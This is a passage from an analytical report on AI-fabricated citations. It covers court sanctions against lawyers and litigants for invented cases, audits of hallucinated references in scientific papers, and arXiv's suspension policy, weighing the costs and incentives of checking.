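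Other judges stayed in that range for a while. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes a New York federal magistrate judge who wrote in April 2025 that sanctions tended to be between $1,500 and $5,000.

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, led to $110,204.38 in fines and legal fees in December 2025. Three briefs filed over five months contained 15 invented cases and eight false quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles*, an article on NWSidebar, a Washington State lawyers' blog. The judge fined the lead lawyer $500 for each case and $1,000 for each quotation, a total of $15,500, using rates that Oregon's appeals court had recently set. The other side's legal fees made up the remaining $94,704.38. The judge also struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, because one of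 the plaintiffs seemed to have helped produce the fakes with an AI tool.

In *Whiting*, in March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them jointly to pay the other side's full legal fees for three appeals and double its costs. Judge Bush justified the amount partly by saying that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", since such cases kept occurring.

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Lawyers may mind the suspension more than the fine. The two must also certify their use of AI in filings to that court for two years. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 US matters from a company that sells legal data, unlicensed law graduates wrote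 the arguments in the briefs, and no attorney checked their citations.

Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer in Charlotin's database as of October 2026. Only 158 carried a sum of money above a token dollar, so a lawyer caught by a judge still has a good chance of paying nothing. The median among those 158 was $3,000, including any fees owed to the other side. Charlotin marked 116 of the 587 entries as leading to a professional sanction.

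### What owning up was worth

Judges often say that an honest answer would have helped. The table compares how lawyers responded when someone challenged their citations. The details come from Vaquill, NWSidebar, and the opinions in *Farris* and *Whiting*.

| Case | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025) | The firm promptly admitted two fake citations and took remedial steps | The court was satisfied |
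| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | The lawyers withdrew the motions promptly and admitted using AI | $3,000 and removal from the case for the drafter, $1,000 each for two lawyers who signed |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | The lawyers admitted using ChatGPT as soon as the court demanded an explanation | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar for three lawyers; no fine |
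| *Farris* (2026) | The lawyer made a full and timely admission | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, possible discipline |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | The lawyer's first answer left out AI | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | One lawyer denied AI use three times, then called it "possible" | $2,500 and a six-month suspension each |
| *Whiting* (2026) | The lawyers refused to answer and called the court's order void | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs |

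The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions on a more forthcoming lawyer, and the Ninth Circuit wrote much the same in *Lnu*, though less firmly. Candour clearly matters, but the lawyers in *Johnson* and *Farris* were removed from their cases despite it. The cases also differ in other ways. Both *Whiting* lawyers had been disciplined before for dishonesty towards a court, and their briefs contained far more errors than the two at issue in *Green Building*. Some lawyers who corrected a mistake at once may be missing from this list because the judge saw no need for an order.

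A lawyer who corrects a fabricated citation or quotation also has to correct the argument that relied on it. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law attributed to them, which the judge called a "coverup". *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the same problem in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware decision of November 2026. After being told that his quotations did not exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

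The heaviest sanctions mostly punish what lawyers do after someone catches them. The Ninth Circuit said its discipline was for the repeated lack of candour. That gives lawyers a strong reason to confess, but it gives a busy lawyer much less reason to look up thirty cases before filing, because a lawyer who expects no fakes doesn't expect to have anything to confess.

Some lawyers have filed fabricated citations again after a warning. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised that it would not happen again, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

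### What the counts include

On 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,184 decisions worldwide, of which 1,492 came from US courts. According to Vaquill's breakdown, 885 of the US decisions (roughly 60%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (roughly 40%) involved lawyers. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Robert adds that coverage is best for the United States because its court records are easier to access, so the US share is weak evidence of where the problem is worst.

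To be included in the database, a decision must discuss AI in more than passing, and the court must normally have found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Decisions count equally whether the court ordered a suspension, gave a warning or imposed no penalty.

*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 211 non-existent cases in 111 published decisions from 42 Canadian courts and tribunals, dated between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Self-represented litigants accounted for 87 of the 111, a much larger share than in the United States. The figure of 211 is an undercount, because in 54 decisions the judge mentioned fake cases without identifying them. In 29 of the decisions, the court did not establish whether AI was responsible. Macintosh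 Zheng is building a citation checker and so has an interest in the problem looking large, but is open about what the search method can find.

British counts vary widely by source. A Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 by late October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

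None of these figures is a base rate, which would require counts of all filings and all fabrications. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, attempts to supply a denominator. One commercial database holds about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, and Charlotin had recorded some 955 American decisions at the time, or about one for every 41,000 cases. At that rate, it would not be worth paying a clerk to look up citations. In the worked example above, checking was worth its cost only when at least 1.5% of briefs contained a fabrication, a share roughly 600 times higher.

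But the estimate must be far too low, because it counts only fakes that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about, and divides them by a total that includes millions of cases, such as uncontested debts, in which nobody files a legal argument. Researchers could estimate the real rate by checking every citation in a few thousand randomly chosen briefs. Until someone does, judges could cite the same database to support assuming that one brief in ten thousand contains a fake or that one in fifty does. Charlotin, who has collected more than two thousand decisions, thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

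### Have penalties slowed the cases?

US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 10 October. By the start of 2026, lawyers had known about *Mata* for two and a half years, and penalties had been growing since 2025.

This doesn't show that the penalties failed, although Bush comes close to saying they did in *Whiting*. Lawyers were also using AI much more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% the year before. If lawyers use AI on many more briefs, the number of fakes can rise even while each lawyer becomes more careful, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the fines.

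Charlotin's quarterly count has started to fall. Robert gives 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Part of that fall is due to late discovery. Bloomberg Government reported that the database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the November total dating from before 2026. Charlotin therefore found more than 200 older decisions after the year had ended. The recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way, which could considerably shrink the drop from the first quarter to the third. But the fourth quarter is running at well under half the pace of the first, and it would take an unusually large number of late finds to close that gap.

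Charlotin attributes the apparent fall mostly to better AI models and tools. Penalties are a less obvious cause, because most of the people in the database are not lawyers and so cannot be suspended or referred to a bar association. A quarterly breakdown by type of litigant would show whether the numbers are falling as fast among them as among lawyers. If they are, better software is the more likely explanation.

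One older study points the other way. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell sharply after GPT-3.5 and then stopped falling. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, a higher rate than some earlier versions. If the errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one error. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the decline in cases came later, so Charlotin may still be right.

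Judges may also be writing about fake citations less often. Repeating the same reprimand is tedious, and a fake that a judge ignores is not counted. Fakes may be getting harder to notice too, since a false description of a real case is less conspicuous than a case that no database contains.

### Who pays for the checking

Fabricated citations first take up the court's time. In *Whiting* the judges had to verify every citation before they could decide on a sanction, and Bush adds that they must now independently check everything those two lawyers write. That is default distrust applied to named people after proof of misconduct, and few would object to it. Judges complain more about the ordinary cases. Bloomberg Government quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, one of the busiest federal courts in the country, who wrote that there were scant resources for finding false citations. A fine paid to the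 court or the treasury does not restore the time the judge spent checking.

Opponents also pay for fabricated citations, though they can sometimes recover the money. The fees in *Couvrette* were about six times the penalty. Bloomberg Government reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

Courts increasingly expect lawyers to catch fabricated citations in their opponents' filings, and may deny them fees if they don't. In *Noland*, the California judges fined the offending lawyer $10,000 and agreed that the appeal was frivolous, but refused to award fees to the other side because its lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* collects similar decisions. A Minnesota judge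 found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the other side's cases and wrote that the court should not be the last line of defence, but imposed no sanction. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, a New York judge ordered both sides' lawyers to explain themselves.

A federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed several bad citations in a motion and began to draft an order, but held it back to see whether the other side would also use false citations. The other side did not, and it flagged one false quotation.

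There is a good argument for refusing fees to lawyers who didn't check their opponent's citations, since it gives them a reason to look. A lawyer who intends to answer an argument should read the cases behind it anyway, so noticing that one does not exist takes little extra work, and an opposing lawyer has a motive to look that a clerk lacks. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects in the ABA Journal article that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is a slippery slope. He notes that lawyers used to look up only the citations that seemed questionable, and that this is no longer enough. Each client now pays to have both sides' citations checked and recovers the cost of checking the opponent's only if there was a fabrication to find, so anyone with an honest opponent pays more. Relying on opponents to check also gives no protection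 where the opponent has no lawyer, or where both sides file fakes, as happened in a Mississippi contract dispute in 2026 in which the judge sanctioned lawyers for both parties.

Local counsel are a third group. An out-of-state lawyer usually cannot appear in a case without a locally licensed colleague, and some of these colleagues do little more than lend their name. The judge in *Couvrette* ordered the Oregon lawyer in that role to pay about $14,000 for failing to catch the fakes, a decision listed in Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In the Mississippi dispute, the judge removed two local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each for not reviewing filings that others had written.

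Clients often suffer most. The *Couvrette* plaintiffs lost their claims, though one of them may have shared the blame. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a Nebraska divorce appeal, the state's highest court struck out the brief and dismissed the appeal because of the lawyer's citations. Farris, the defendant in the Sixth Circuit case, had to start his appeal again with a new lawyer and new briefs while he served his sentence. The judges in *Whiting* declined to sanction the client, because they had no evidence that he took part. But Bush acknowledges that courts will now view the lawyers' other clients with scepticism too.

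Joan Pablo Torres Campos sought shared custody of a dog, and his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres Campos's own lawyer replied without noticing and later drafted an order that cited both cases as real, and the judge signed it. On appeal, Torres Campos argued that the trial court had relied on cases that did not exist. The appeals court agreed but held that he had forfeited the argument because his lawyer had put the cases into the order.

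### Prosecutors, police and judges

People defer more to documents from public offices, so fabrications in them do more damage. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge in North Carolina found that a government attorney had drafted a brief with AI, failed to check it, and knowingly filed it with false quotations and misstated holdings. He had already left the job, and the judge limited the sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences the attorney had suffered.

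In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026, and two judges called the explanation unsatisfactory. According to a *Guardian* report excerpted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the citation came from an AI-generated answer that appeared during an internet search. The prosecutor may therefore never have opened a chatbot, and she might not have thought of a rule about declaring AI tools.

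Bot Mutiny describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would get the highest sentence and make a reader weep. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence unchanged but said that no officer should prepare a witness statement this way. A citation lookup cannot detect this kind of fabrication, and only the mother could say whether the statement was hers.

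Judges have also issued faulty rulings, including two US federal judges whom the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised publicly in 2025. A false citation in a ruling can spread in a way that one in a brief cannot, because other courts treat rulings as law. The UNC Law Library account shows how easily this might happen by accident. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his published decision in *Mata*, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake text, with working links to the other fake cases it cited. The companies removed the text within days, and both now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented authorities. According to the same account, only one other court had cited the fake opinion by June 2026, and it did so to discipline another lawyer.

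### Verification rules and automated checks

In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry but leaves the lawyer to work out what is reasonable. Florida's rule specifies what must be checked, however the citation was produced. It plainly covers invented cases, but it is less clear whether a real case that doesn't support the argument counts as "accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided that existing rules were enough.

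Macintosh Zheng points out that a self-represented litigant who doesn't know that AI invents cases will certify invented ones in good faith. The certificate may still help if its wording prompts people to look cases up, and a link to a free lookup tool on the form would make that easier. Liu and colleagues found that US courts' guidance for people without lawyers did not mention AI or invented citations, and they recommend that it cover both and explain how to check citations.

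They also suggest that courts check citations themselves, with software that screens filings on arrival. To test this, they planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of citations that paired a real reference with the wrong case name. It caught 82.6% of false quotations and 84.0% of misstated holdings, and newer models may well do better on these two. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, and a better model would not help there because the free databases often leave out the official page numbers. It also found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs that the lawyers had missed.

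Besides these detection rates, a court would want to know how often the software flags a sound citation. This matters more in real filings than in the test, because *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the source of these results, says errors are much more common in its test set than in practice, with planted errors in 1,107 of 4,499 citations. If the software wrongly flagged one sound citation in a hundred, about a quarter of honest briefs with thirty citations would receive at least one flag. That would be intolerable if flagged briefs were rejected, but a court could have a clerk check them instead. Using the figures from the earlier example, a $50 check of only the flagged briefs, if it cleared the honest ones, would be worth its cost once about 0.3% of briefs contained a fabrication, compared with 1.5% for checking every brief by hand.

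People need a way to prove that a case they cited is real when software cannot find it. In *Whiting* and *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit asked the lawyers for Westlaw or Lexis copies of every case they had cited. A law firm can provide these in an hour, but many opinions are behind those companies' paywalls, so a litigant without a subscription may be unable to prove that a genuine case exists. Liu and colleagues therefore want courts to publish all their opinions free, with official page numbers. Canada comes closer through CanLII, a free national database, though it did not allow access by automated checkers when Liu and colleagues wrote.

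## Checking references, data and authors in science

A judge can check most of the law a brief relies on by reading every case it cites, but a scientific paper also relies on events in a laboratory or hospital that an editor cannot look up. Editors can still check, roughly from least to most expensive, whether the references exist, whether the authors copied text or images, whether the data are plausible, whether the study took place, and whether somebody else gets the same result.

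### Looking up the references

Software does the first check. It extracts the paper's reference list, splits each entry into authors, title, journal and year, searches databases such as Crossref and Google Scholar for the title, and scores how similar the best match is. Xu and colleagues set their cutoff at 90% similarity, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. A person checks any reference that scores below the cutoff.

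In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) put the computing cost of scanning one venue's papers at about four cents a paper. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. At that price, the computing to scan them all would have cost about $1,600.

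Most of the expense of checking references with software is the time people spend sorting through the ones it flags. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had already verified by hand, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker, built by Russinovich's team, caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references. The tools misread PDF files, and their databases had gaps. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. Still, an editor who gets 20 false alarms on a paper with 40 references might as well check every reference by hand.

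Xu and colleagues' own tool raised false alarms far less often, wrongly flagging about one reference in 1,200 after they discarded garbled entries. This was partly because it compared only titles, so it would miss a reference with a real title and invented authors.

Some references mix real and false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue that names prominent scholars in the field as authors, though none of them wrote the paper. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, calls these references "chimeric" and found two that had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. A reader who followed the number would have found a real paper with a similar title.

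As with court cases, confirming that a cited paper exists does not show that it supports the claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from AI research tools that search a database and found that such tools almost never invent papers. In Tay's account, the remaining problems are small errors in the details and real papers cited for claims they do not support. If so, checking that papers exist will catch fewer errors as these tools spread, while misused references will remain.

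A database entry is becoming less reliable evidence that a cited work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that entries matching no real publication have multiplied since 2024. Their own method accepts a reference if several papers cite the same title, so it would accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

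### How many papers contain invented references

Several teams have run such checks over whole conferences and archives. Xu and colleagues covered eight conferences on AI and computer security. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, covered the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, scanned papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses that scan.

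Two audits are much larger. Zhao and colleagues took 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some references have always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they measured the failure rate before chatbots arrived and counted only the excess, without deciding which individual references were invented. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited PubMed Central for a letter to *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describe that audit.

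| Audit | Sample | Share with invented references | Errors in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 conference papers, 2020–2025 | 1.07% of papers, 1.61% in 2025 (includes some real works with badly wrong titles) | 71% of flags were false alarms, which people removed; no misses among 400 unflagged references |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers, 2024–2025 | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 | 90% of flagged papers were false alarms, which people removed; checked only references that mention ACL venues or arXiv |
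| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% of papers | Staff confirmed each flag |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers from four AI and security conferences | About 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security have two or more | Counts "likely" cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers, 2020 to August 2025 | By August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN, 0.27% in PubMed Central | Assumes ordinary matching failures stayed at their old rate |
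| Topaz's team, in Retraction Watch and CIDRAP | 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 0.04% of papers in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | About 91% of flags correct; misses not estimated |
| İlter | 50 arXiv surveys about language models | 0.14% of references, 8% of papers | One person made the final judgements, with an AI assistant |

Every audit that tracked invented references over time found a rising rate, but the estimates differ, sometimes for the same papers. For NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero found an invented reference in one paper in ninety, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two in one paper in twenty. Russinovich and colleagues also count real works cited with substantially wrong author lists, and their tool flags references readily, although it searches the web again before deciding doubtful cases. The true figure is probably in between.

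The two estimates for biomedicine are much further apart. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is dozens of times higher, even allowing for the rise over time. Topaz's figure is surely too low, because the team could check only references with an identifier such as a PubMed number, and invented references often have none. Practical Neurology lists this among the audit's limitations. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more obscure sources than they did in 2022.

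The first version of İlter's audit, in January 2026, wrongly reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers led nowhere. None of the 939 references it flagged was a fabrication. After a reader asked how the figures fitted together, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files instead of from PDFs. The original software had lost the spaces between words, so it had joined each paper's identifier to the web address after it, failed to look up the result, and recorded the identifier as invented. It had also treated scraps of tables as references. It had extracted no references at all from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 references that really were invented.

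Not every bad reference comes from AI. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 in Xu and colleagues' sample, so more than half of the 2025 rate would probably have occurred without any change in habits. A 2022 security paper cites a conference paper called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. Sixteen papers cite a well-known AI method under the same wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that handles peer review for many AI conferences. Over 40% of the authors they surveyed admitted pasting in references without checking them.

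These figures suggest that between 1% and 5% of papers at AI conferences in 2025 contained invented references. In the worked example, checking every submission by hand was worth the cost if more than 1.5% contained a fabrication. But that threshold assumes each fabrication does $5,000 of damage, and one invented reference among forty, in a paper whose experiments are sound, does much less harm than an invented case at the centre of a legal argument. Checking is worth more if an invented reference is a sign that the rest of the paper is unreliable, and arXiv now treats it as one.

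### arXiv's one-year suspension

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban from arXiv for authors who submit AI output without checking it. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check the output, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper," according to 404 Media. His examples were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary or a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers. A moderator has to find the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web.

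arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026) in July. A detection algorithm picks out suspect submissions, and readers can file complaints about papers that have already appeared. All co-authors are jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If somebody added them without their knowledge, arXiv treats that as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned.

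Dietterich's announcement said that after the ban, everything an author submitted would first need acceptance by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Sigurðsson describes a milder policy, in which authors can ask for reinstatement, arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases" depending on the offence, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

Physics collaborations can have thousands of members, and suspending them all for one person's reference list would be absurd. arXiv would instead let the collaboration identify whoever posted the paper without clearance and impose the main sanction on that person. arXiv would also flag them for close inspection and might suspend them. Sigurðsson mentions several cases in which a member bypassed the internal process or outsiders put a collaboration's name on a paper without telling it.

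Joint responsibility gives every co-author a reason to read the reference list. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references become much rarer as teams grow, which fits the idea that more readers catch more errors, though larger teams also tend to include more experienced people. They also found that researchers whose papers had invented references had published much less before 2023 than comparable researchers, 62% less on arXiv. The ban will therefore mostly affect newcomers, who may depend on arXiv more than established researchers do.

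Of the two kinds of evidence in Dietterich's announcement, a chatbot's instruction left in a table is stronger than a single reference that cannot be found, because the instruction proves that nobody read the table. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors pick up bad references from Google Scholar and reference managers, and argue that an invented reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty. An author who used the faulty OpenReview button was careless but may not have used AI. Several untraceable references in one paper are much harder to explain innocently.

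There is some evidence that papers with invented references tend to have other problems, but it doesn't show that one invented reference makes the whole paper untrustworthy. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, yet by August 2025 the submissions they rejected had a rate of invented references of 2.2%, compared with 0.39% among the papers they accepted. In İlter's sample, the two papers with the most fabrications also had many other faults in their reference lists. But Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth is in papers where fewer than a tenth of the references fail to match, and these look like ordinary papers whose authors accepted a few bad suggestions. A direct test would compare how often the main results hold up in these papers and in similar papers without invented references.

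Conferences penalise invented references differently. ACL 2026 threw out more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and senior reviewers confirmed that the works did not exist. Its chairs said it made no difference whether a person or a machine had invented them, so they did not have to prove AI use. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process. ICLR, another large AI conference, also rejects papers with invented references without review. According to GPTZero, which supplies the software, EMNLP will check every reference in every submission, and one that people cannot verify may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. That is a looser standard than confirming that a work does not exist. Of the 326 doubtful references that İlter examined by hand, 19 were real works that the databases had missed,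 and fewer than 19 were fabricated.

After GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that it was monitoring developments. The post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, interpreted this as a sign that the leadership did not know what to do about the affected papers.

### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

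Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, praised the policy's aim but doubted that it would work. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), he noted that thousands of manuscripts with invented references reach arXiv each year. Judging every case and hearing every appeal will be onerous for arXiv's staff, but if they pursue only a few cases, the risk to authors will be too small to change their habits. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more favourable in the same article. She said that research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them, and that this one is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell authorship.

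arXiv has conceded part of Richardson's point. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growing number of submissions held back for review puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. There are enough tools, in Sigurðsson's view. The hard part is testing them and building them into a working system, because each stays useful only briefly as AI changes and users adapt. That deals with detection, but Richardson's worry was mainly about judging the cases after detection.

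Sakai and colleagues' screen flagged 2,950 of 17,842 papers, but people found an invented reference in only 295 of those, so it raised a false alarm on 15% of sound papers. If arXiv had used the same screen and its submissions were similar, its moderators would have had to clear about 6,000 sound papers by hand in September 2026, on top of the almost 9,000 support tickets that Boboris reports for that month. By then arXiv was preparing to cap how many papers one person may submit.

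Counting the flags in each paper makes the job easier, since 5% of papers with one flag contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Pursuing only papers with four or more flags would mean roughly 170 cases a month at arXiv's volume, about 130 of them well founded, which a small team could manage. But it would miss about four in five of the affected papers, most of which had only one or two flags.

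Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the penalty costs the author the equivalent of $20,000 and that looking up the references takes $100 worth of time. A one-in-five chance of getting caught is then more than enough to deter a deliberate cheat. A careless author will look up the references only if they think the draft has at least a 2.5% chance of containing an invented one, and anyone who knows how chatbots handled references in 2025 should put the chance at least that high. Richardson's dilemma is therefore less severe than it sounds, provided that arXiv publicises its cases. Selecting the papers with the most flags is also fairer than it looks, because the evidence against them is strongest.

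The Next Web observes that the rule will not catch people who use AI to invent plausible data or to write fluent papers with no substance. More staff would not change that, and catching these people requires the more expensive checks.

### Copied images, implausible data and invented studies

Plagiarism software finds passages in a manuscript that match earlier publications. An editor can tell within a few minutes whether a match is a standard description of a method or someone else's findings. But a chatbot can reword a stolen paragraph so that nothing matches.

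Image checks look for duplicated pictures, such as one photograph of cells used for two different experiments. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* applied them to 608 animal studies of a type of brain haemorrhage. It classed 250 as suspicious, including a few that journals had already corrected or retracted. It cleared only seven after contacting editors or authors or looking again, which left 243 problematic papers, or 40% of the total.

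The check looks extremely accurate because problems were common in this field. It wrongly flagged seven of the 365 papers without a problem, about 2%. In a field where only one paper in a hundred has a problem, only about a third of the papers it flagged would have one, and an editor would need to ask for the original photographs before accusing anyone. Image checks also miss pictures that nobody has used before, which AI can now generate.

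Checks on data begin with arithmetic. If 20 patients each rate their pain in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains an error. Anyone can run this check, or Carlisle's test, in minutes from the published tables. Checking the individual patients' records takes a statistician hours or days, but it probably finds much more, as Carlisle's results suggest. It can reveal repeated rows, or patients who all came in on a Sunday. It fails against a forger who simulates records carefully, which AI also makes easier.

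An editor can check whether a study took place by asking for its registration and ethics approval, then writing to the ethics committee and the hospital to confirm them. This takes little staff time but can mean weeks of waiting. It would probably have exposed the invented mannitol trials, though it would not expose a real trial with altered results. Regulators can go further and inspect the trial's sites and records. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* examines whether published papers mention what such inspections found. It notes that many papers appear before the agency's public report, so readers would learn of a bad inspection only if the journal later added a correction.

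Looking at patterns among authors and papers takes less work. For *Fake publications in biomedical science*, Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to published authors, derived a simple rule for flagging possible fakes, and applied it to 17,120 publications. A rule like this can give a rough idea of how many papers come from paper mills, but using it to reject a particular paper would punish honest people who happen to resemble a paper mill's customers.

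Reproduction is the last and most expensive check. If the authors supply their data and code, someone else can rerun the analysis in a few hours or days. Rerunning it catches mistakes and undisclosed choices, but an analysis of invented data will reproduce too. Repeating the experiment with new patients or animals can expose invented data, but it can cost as much as the original study, and a different result does not prove that anyone lied.

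Journals rarely do the costly checks before publication, and retracting papers afterwards is a poor substitute. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, publishers retracted around 11 in every 10,000 papers between 2000 and 2024. Carlisle found false data in about 100 times that share of trials.

### Distrusting a whole class of papers

An institution that lacks the resources to check each paper can set a stricter requirement for every paper of a certain kind. Under a rule from October 2025, arXiv requires computer science review papers and position papers, which argue for a view, to pass peer review before it will accept them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Moderators had previously decided case by case, according to the HKUST Library.

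arXiv blamed AI for adding to a flood of such papers but gave no figures. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, supplied some, using two methods of detecting AI text. AI-written papers were indeed more common among reviews than among other papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and in absolute numbers those included almost six times as many AI-written papers as the reviews did. The rule therefore leaves most of the AI-written papers alone. It also falls unevenly: the section on computers and society could lose half its papers.

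Antoniak measured who or what wrote the papers, so the figures do not show how much sound work the rule keeps out. İlter's sample offers a hint. It contained 50 surveys posted to arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026, around the time the rule came in, and 46 of them had no invented references. Some of the 46 may be worthless for other reasons, and some had perhaps already passed peer review. Even so, if most surveys are like these, a rule against fabrication would mostly target papers without invented references, and the rule makes more sense as a way to limit a flood of papers that say nothing new.

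Peer review is also poor at catching invented references, the fault that Dietterich's announcement treats as decisive. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found 85% of the invented references still in the published versions. Peer review does delay surveys and limit their volume, because each has to wait its turn at a journal. The delay does less harm than a refusal would, since authors can post elsewhere in the meantime. Stanford's library advertised the Stanford Digital Repository to authors affected by the rule, though a paper there will presumably reach fewer readers.

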